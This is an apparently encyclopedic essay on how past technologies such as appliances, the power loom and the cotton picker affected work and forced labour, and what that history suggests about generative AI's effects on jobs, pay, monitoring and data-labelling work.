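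The economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Engines of Liberation* (2005). They built a model in which families decide whether to buy appliances and whether the wife takes a paid job. In the model, more wives take jobs as appliances become cheaper, which accounts for more than half of the rise in married women's employment in the United States between 1900 and 1980. The model shows that appliances could have had a large effect, but it is weaker evidence that they did, because women's pay, office work, contraception and employers' attitudes to married women were also changing.

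In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey combined surveys of how Americans spent their time. She estimated that women of working age did about 6 hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the century. Averaged over the whole population, housework increased slightly.

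Most American homes had electricity, running water and a refrigerator well before 1965, so the larger fall in housework hours came after homes had the main machines. This supports Cowan's argument for the first half of the century. It is also compatible with a weaker version of Greenwood's argument, in which appliances made it possible to run a home in less time, but many women cut their hours only when they could get a paid job worth taking. Until then, they used much of the time saved to raise the family's standard of living. Housework hours don't measure that benefit, although someone who washes twice as many clothes in the same time gets no more rest.

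### How much technology contributed to the decline of forced labour

The claim that machines free people applies most literally to slavery and other forced labour, which have declined enormously since the Industrial Revolution began. Our World in Data's *Tracking historical progress against slavery and forced labor* (2026) covers the territories of 174 present-day countries. In 1789, 165 of them had large-scale forced labour. The number was still almost 100 at the end of the Second World War, but fell to 31 by 1975 and nine by 2024: Afghanistan, Eritrea, Eswatini, Laos, Mauritania, North Korea, Qatar, South Sudan and Sudan.

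The underlying data come from Varieties of Democracy, a project at the University of Gothenburg that surveys about 3,500 experts on individual countries. They rate freedom from forced labour from 0 to 4, separately for men and women. Our World in Data counts forced labour as large-scale if either score is 0 (it is widespread and the state accepts it) or 1 (it is substantial and the state cannot or will not contain it). The ratings go back far enough to date the end of large-scale forced labour in 112 countries. For another 39, Our World in Data used the date for an earlier state that governed the same territory, and it researched the last 23 itself.

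The count gives small and large countries equal weight, so it can't show how many people were in forced labour. It also depends on what counts as large-scale forced labour. It dates the end of the practice in the United States to 1865, although the camps on the Mississippi came later, in 1927. It stops including China in 1979, although there are reports that the Chinese government forces Uyghurs to work. Including such cases does not change the overall trend. A separate count of legal bans, Gapminder's *Legal Slavery v1*, also shows a steep decline, though Gapminder warns that governments do not always enforce their bans.

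In several of the largest cases, forced labour ended before machines took over the work, which suggests that machines were not the main cause. American slavery ended 83 years before manufacturers sold a practical cotton picker, and people in Cuba still cut sugar cane by hand when Spain freed the last enslaved people there in 1886. About as many countries left the list in the thirty years after 1945 as in the previous century and a half. Our World in Data links this to decolonisation, which dismantled the European empires' forced labour systems. The count somewhat exaggerates the speed, because one empire's change of policy could take many present-day countries off the list at once.

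Technology may have helped reduce forced labour indirectly. Industry created jobs that gave some people a better alternative, and richer governments could afford to pay for work they had once compelled. But wealth has not ended forced labour. Common Dreams (2022) quotes an estimate by the International Labour Organization and two other bodies that 52 per cent of all forced labour is in upper-middle-income or high-income countries. About half of the world's people live in those countries, so forced labour is about as common there as elsewhere. Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world, is still on the list of nine.

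### What emancipation was worth

Machines and emancipation are hard to compare because historians usually measure the effects of machines in wages and those of emancipation in legal rights. Allen and colleagues' model of the American economy in 1860 allows a rough comparison by holding technology constant and changing only the law. They estimate that freedom was worth a wage rise of 1,192 per cent, which means that a slaveholder would have had to pay an enslaved person about thirteen times as much to get the same work by consent.

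The gains from choosing how hard to work, from keeping one's earnings and from choosing a job and a place to live multiply:

4.61 × 1.81 × 1.55 ≈ 12.9

British real wages would have taken about 160 years to rise this much at the rate they grew between 1860 and 1900. The comparison is loose because Allen and colleagues used a model to estimate welfare, not pay. But they regard their estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out the value of being safe from violence and abuse.

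Almost all the losses in the model fall on slaveholders, whose profits disappear. Free workers lose 0.7 per cent, because freed people move to the better places and compete with them there. Southern farm output falls by 29 per cent as people leave the land, but manufacturing across the country grows by 27 per cent.

Freed people did not receive all of this gain. The end of slavery gave them the right to leave, but Black southerners moved much less after the Civil War than the model predicts. Allen and colleagues suggest that some may have stayed because of family ties, racial violence and the Black Codes, laws that southern states passed to restrict freed people.

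### What differed from the earlier cases

The cotton gin and the cotton picker each removed a bottleneck in cotton production. After the gin, planters needed more field hands and could buy enslaved people to do the work. By the time of the picker, they needed fewer workers, who were now free to leave. Displaced pickers, like the handloom weavers before them, could legally seek other work, but their pay fell because there were too few good jobs within reach. British workers after 1850 did better because the economy was creating other work faster than machines replaced it.

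It also mattered who owned the machine. A family that bought a washing machine could decide how to use the hours it saved, but a mill hand whose spindles ran faster had no such choice unless Parliament or a union limited the working day.

Forced labour can continue even after a machine makes it unnecessary. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished American slavery, still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, as Anchorage Daily News' *U.S. among 17 countries that practice forced labor* (2023) notes in its account of a report by the human rights group Walk Free. In Turkmenistan, the state was still forcing people to pick cotton in 2023, three-quarters of a century after International Harvester began selling its mechanical picker.

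## What these cases are used to argue about artificial intelligence

Economists, journalists and campaigners use this history, especially the handloom weavers and the slow growth of British wages, to argue about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to workers. Most have in mind generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request and that came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

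### The argument from the weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson wrote their study of the weavers partly as a warning about AI. They expect AI to harm workers if employers use it mainly to replace people and monitor those who remain. They believe it could help workers if it created new tasks or gave people better information for solving problems, and that this is technically feasible. They regard the outcome as a choice. They think British mill owners also had a choice, because factories could have run without such long hours or harsh conditions.

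They are not hopeful about the present course. They write that since about 1980, automation has been rapid, American wages have not risen much, and the real pay of a significant fraction of workers has fallen. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of their study from May 2026, stresses that workers would need bargaining power as well as new tasks.

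Others use the history more loosely. Fortune (2026) suggests that Engels' pause may be happening again in the United States. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, cites Allen when it blames the pause on workers' weak bargaining power, but Allen blamed a shortage of capital, and his model reproduces the pause without bargaining. If a shortage of capital was the problem, high profits from AI could eventually pay for investment that raises wages, and a tax that discouraged investment would delay this. If weak bargaining power was the problem instead, workers would gain little by waiting for that investment.

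### The critics

Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, calls the claim that workers waited fifty years for any benefit "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". He was writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. He says war debt, bad harvests and slow productivity growth left little new output for either workers or owners. He also argues that competition forced firms with new machines to cut their prices, so they could not keep the gains for long. In his view, activists repeat the gloomy account of the period because they want to slow AI down or stop it.

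Atkinson is right that historians dispute the wage figures. But slow productivity growth explains the slow rise in wages rather than disproving it. Even Crafts finds that living standards improved slowly. Competition did pass much of the gain on to people who bought cloth, but that did little for weavers. Atkinson does not discuss the weavers, whose losses hardly anyone disputes.

Crafts objects more carefully, writing that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving technology badly reducing labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". Steam power became cheaper far more slowly than computers have. It contributed most to British productivity between 1850 and 1870, nearly a hundred years after James Watt patented his engine. Crafts accepts that machines ruined some workers but denies that this was typical of the economy. His argument also makes the Industrial Revolution a poor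 source of reassurance, because it was too slow to show how workers would fare under rapid change.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) relies on Crafts to argue that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented. In 1830 all the steam engines in Britain produced about as much power as 1,000 modern cars, and the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. The article blames politicians, who kept grain expensive, more than machines. However, employment totals can hide large losses. The women who had spun yarn at home between spells of farm work would not have appeared as unemployed when they lost that income.

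The article also describes what would prove it wrong. Since 1300, according to the economist Robert Gordon, output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5 per cent a year. One warning sign would be output per person in America growing faster than that while real wages are weak and profits jump. Another would be heavy job losses in many industries. The Economist expects any such losses to come in a recession, when firms have to make radical changes to survive.

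### How closely AI resembles the power loom

People have taken up AI much faster than mill owners took up the power loom, which was still rare after some thirty years of development. By the middle of 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, 46 per cent of adults in an American survey used language models, the software behind such chatbots, at work, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

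Use of AI can spread long before work changes much, since someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user. Kishtainy (2025) points out in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that steam, electricity and computing brought their full benefits only after firms had reorganised around them. Computing reached that point faster than steam, and he expects AI to be faster than earlier technologies. Speed matters because a trade can shrink fairly painlessly over decades, as English bootmaking did when young men stopped entering it. If a trade shrank in five years, employers would have to dismiss people in mid-career.

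AI also affects more kinds of work than the power loom, which did one task in one industry. The same language model can write code, answer customers and draft contracts. If employers need fewer programmers, bookkeepers and call-centre staff at the same time, each group loses some of the jobs it might have moved to. A broad technology can also make more things cheaper, but how much workers gain depends on which prices fall. Cheap cloth helped British workers little while food stayed expensive, and something similar could happen if AI lowered the price of software but not of housing.

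The historical cases differ most from the present in workers' legal rights. Weavers could go to gaol for organising a strike, and most could not vote. Acemoglu and Johnson add that early factory owners agreed among themselves not to hire anyone who had left another local employer. Workers in today's rich democracies can vote, join a union and leave a job without being prosecuted. Even with all these rights, many Americans saw their real pay fall after 1980. Other workers have fewer rights. Anti-Slavery International (2025) reports that companies that assign delivery and similar jobs through an app often deny workers basic labour rights by wrongly classifying them as independent contractors.

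AI is hardest to compare with earlier machines when it comes to new tasks. A power loom could not repair itself or keep the mill's accounts, so people did that work. In the figures Crafts cites, lower-middle-class families, many of them supported by new kinds of work, rose from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. AI might be able to learn new tasks almost as soon as they appear. Kishtainy doubts that it will take over everything, because much of the economy consists of physical work such as cutting hair and looking after toddlers. Whether people keep that work depends on how quickly robots improve. If only physical work remained, displaced office workers would have to compete for it with the people who already do it.

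### If machines did all the work

In 1817 Ricardo told John Barton that no new machine entirely replaced human labour. In a private letter of June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machinery could do everything that workers did, "there would be no demand for labor".

People could still find work if there were too few machines to do everything. But nobody would pay a bookkeeper more than it cost to have a machine keep the same books. If the machine cost £1 an hour, a person who worked at the same speed could earn at most £1 an hour. As machines became cheaper, this limit would fall below what anyone could live on, except in jobs where customers insisted on a human.

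No employer in the historical cases was close to this position. Russian landowners and Mississippi planters used force to keep people because they needed their work. The same need gave other workers, such as English peasants after the Black Death, some leverage. Qin and Cheon describe a milder version of this problem, which every employer faces. An employer buys a person's capacity to work for a certain time, but needs supervision or the worker's cooperation to turn it into actual effort.

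An employer who needed no workers would have no reason to force anyone to work, and would also lose nothing if workers went on strike. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, when a worker can produce nothing of value, the employer neither hires nor threatens her, and she is left with her outside option. This is usually another job, but if machines did those jobs too, she would have only what she owned and what the government or her family gave her.

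The mechanical cotton picker is the closest historical example, though it replaced only one kind of work. Southern planters stopped opposing federal welfare programmes once they no longer needed cheap pickers, but they also told families to leave the farms. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who has argued that workers lose "economic and political bargaining power" as machines become better substitutes for them. If that happened, voters would still outnumber the owners of machines, but how they fared would depend more on taxes and public spending and much less on wages.

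### Effects on jobs and pay so far

Several American studies have looked for early effects of AI on jobs and pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a revision of their earlier paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use the payroll records of millions of workers to compare jobs by how "exposed" they are, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use a government household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree.

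Two other studies focus on pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), published by the investment firm Apollo, measures exposure to AI by what people actually ask the chatbot Claude to do. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) relates wage growth to an index of exposure, and covers only roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release.

| Data | Effect on jobs | Effect on pay |
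|---|---|---|
| Payroll records, to June 2026 | Exposed workers aged 22–25 are 19% below their less exposed peers; no such gap for experienced workers | None on base pay |
| Household survey, summer 2026 | No significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment | – |
| 321 occupations, 2015–2025 | None detected | Real wage growth 6.7% lower in highly exposed jobs |
| 22 occupational groups, 2019 and 2023 | None detected | Growth 6.5 percentage points lower for each extra point of exposure |

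The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups and does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. If both groups started at 100 and employment in the less exposed jobs grew to 110, employment in the exposed jobs would be about 89. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, so most workers already in these jobs have kept them. In this respect, the pattern so far resembles English bootmaking more than handloom weaving.

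The payroll study and the household survey can both be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is still employed. But the evidence that AI caused the gap is limited. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a weaker pattern. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and adjust for rising interest rates, which addresses two of the main rival explanations. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

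A study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, described in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), also found that firms that adopted AI employed fewer junior workers relative to senior ones, mostly because they slowed junior hiring. An analysis that the Yale Budget Lab published in October 2026 found no clear effect on employment in the economy as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

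The evidence on pay is contradictory. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, with the largest effect among low earners and none among top earners. But low-paid Americans' wage growth would probably have slowed after 2023 anyway, because they had received unusually large pay rises during the labour shortage after the pandemic. Slower hiring of young people cannot explain the result, since young people usually earn less and employing fewer of them would raise average pay. In the study of 22 occupational groups, pay in exposed jobs was already growing 3.9 points more slowly between 2015 and 2019. That accounts for more than half of the later gap, and the rest could be due to chance.

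Some workers have gained. In the payroll records, employment is flat or rising in jobs where AI mostly assists people, especially for experienced workers. In the summer of 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, about 6 per cent had a job that had not existed before AI, and 9 per cent believed AI had helped them get a promotion. The 3 per cent is fewer than forty people, and the question did not cover jobs that employers never advertised. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already done to office workers what the power loom did to weavers.

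### Monitoring and the pace of work

The evidence on monitoring and workload comes mostly from workers' own accounts. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) studied Reddit posts by warehouse, delivery and call-centre workers. According to one post, employers compare each worker's speed with the average and discipline those who are slower. Workers then take risks with safety and quality to catch up, the post says, which raises the average that everyone has to meet.

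This rule has no natural stopping point. If ten people pack between 90 and 110 parcels an hour and all of them speed up by ten, the slower ones are still below average. It also removes a defence that pickers had on cotton plantations, where someone who held back could keep her own quota low. A packer who holds back only makes herself look slow, unless her colleagues hold back too. People who post about their jobs online may be unhappier than most, so these accounts are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is.

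Digital monitoring began well before generative AI. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who warned in 1988 that computers would make it cheaper for employers to watch people closely. They fear that AI will extend minute-by-minute control to all kinds of workers, though they accept that employers could also use it to prevent accidents and harassment.

Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their employer's AI, according to a survey described in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Slok suggests that they are reacting to lower pay, but this explanation relies on his disputed wage estimates. The Luddites' demands went beyond pay, and today's workers may also have other reasons.

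### Data labelling

AI has already created a large new kind of work. Developers need people to label images and text, rate a model's answers and remove violent or abusive material. Like cotton picking after the gin, this work became more valuable because of a new technology, but people still had to do it, often far from the technology's users.

In *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report for Germany's development agency GIZ, people consulted about this work say employers use live video to check that workers are at their desks. Workers have to meet targets for volume and accuracy, and employers tolerate few mistakes. Software can evaluate workers and influence their pay and workload. Some workers receive whole projects, while others work through a queue of tasks.

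Conditions can be poor in rich countries too. The CWA, an American union for communications workers, surveyed data workers in the United States and found that only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. Fifty-two per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent believed it would replace their own. A union's survey may attract people with complaints, and workers' predictions about their jobs may be wrong. But if the 36 per cent are right, some of the new tasks will not last long. Data labelling also supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view that new tasks are not enough by themselves.

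### Forced labour aided by digital technology

Bad conditions alone do not make data labelling forced labour, but digital technology can help people who force others to work. In *Digital Servitude*, Dahlstrom (2025) examined this use of technology by reading the claims in civil and criminal labour trafficking cases in US federal courts. Earlier research on technology and trafficking had concentrated on the sex trade.

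Dahlstrom argues that existing trafficking law could deal with much of the problem after modest changes. American courts already recognise forms of coercion other than physical force. The law can protect contractors as well as employees, and it can apply to third parties and to conduct abroad. Halegua, a lawyer who represents victims of forced labour, notes that they have been able to sue since 2003 and that 280 new cases began in 2024. Debt peons in Yucatán had no comparable protection.

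Dahlstrom's evidence cannot show how common digitally aided forced labour is or whether it is increasing, because court claims are allegations and most victims probably never sue. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, cheap tracking lowers the cost of force, much as the telegraph did in Yucatán. But a phone can also help a worker find another job or report abuse, which improves her outside option. Britain's labour-abuse authority, the GLAA, is concerned that AI could contribute to recruitment scams, coercion and exploitation across borders.

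App-based work is harder to classify. Anti-Slavery International cites testimony from 43 migrant delivery workers in the United Arab Emirates, who described recognised signs of forced labour. But its *Platform economy* concedes that involuntariness and coercion, the two parts of the legal definition, are difficult to identify when software assigns the work. An opinion article published by the United Nations University goes further and treats some digital work as forced labour because workers have no economic alternative. That would erase the distinction between poverty and coercion. A threat to close someone's account is a borderline case. It is a nuisance for a worker who can sign up with another app the next day, but a migrant whose right to stay depends on the job could be deported.
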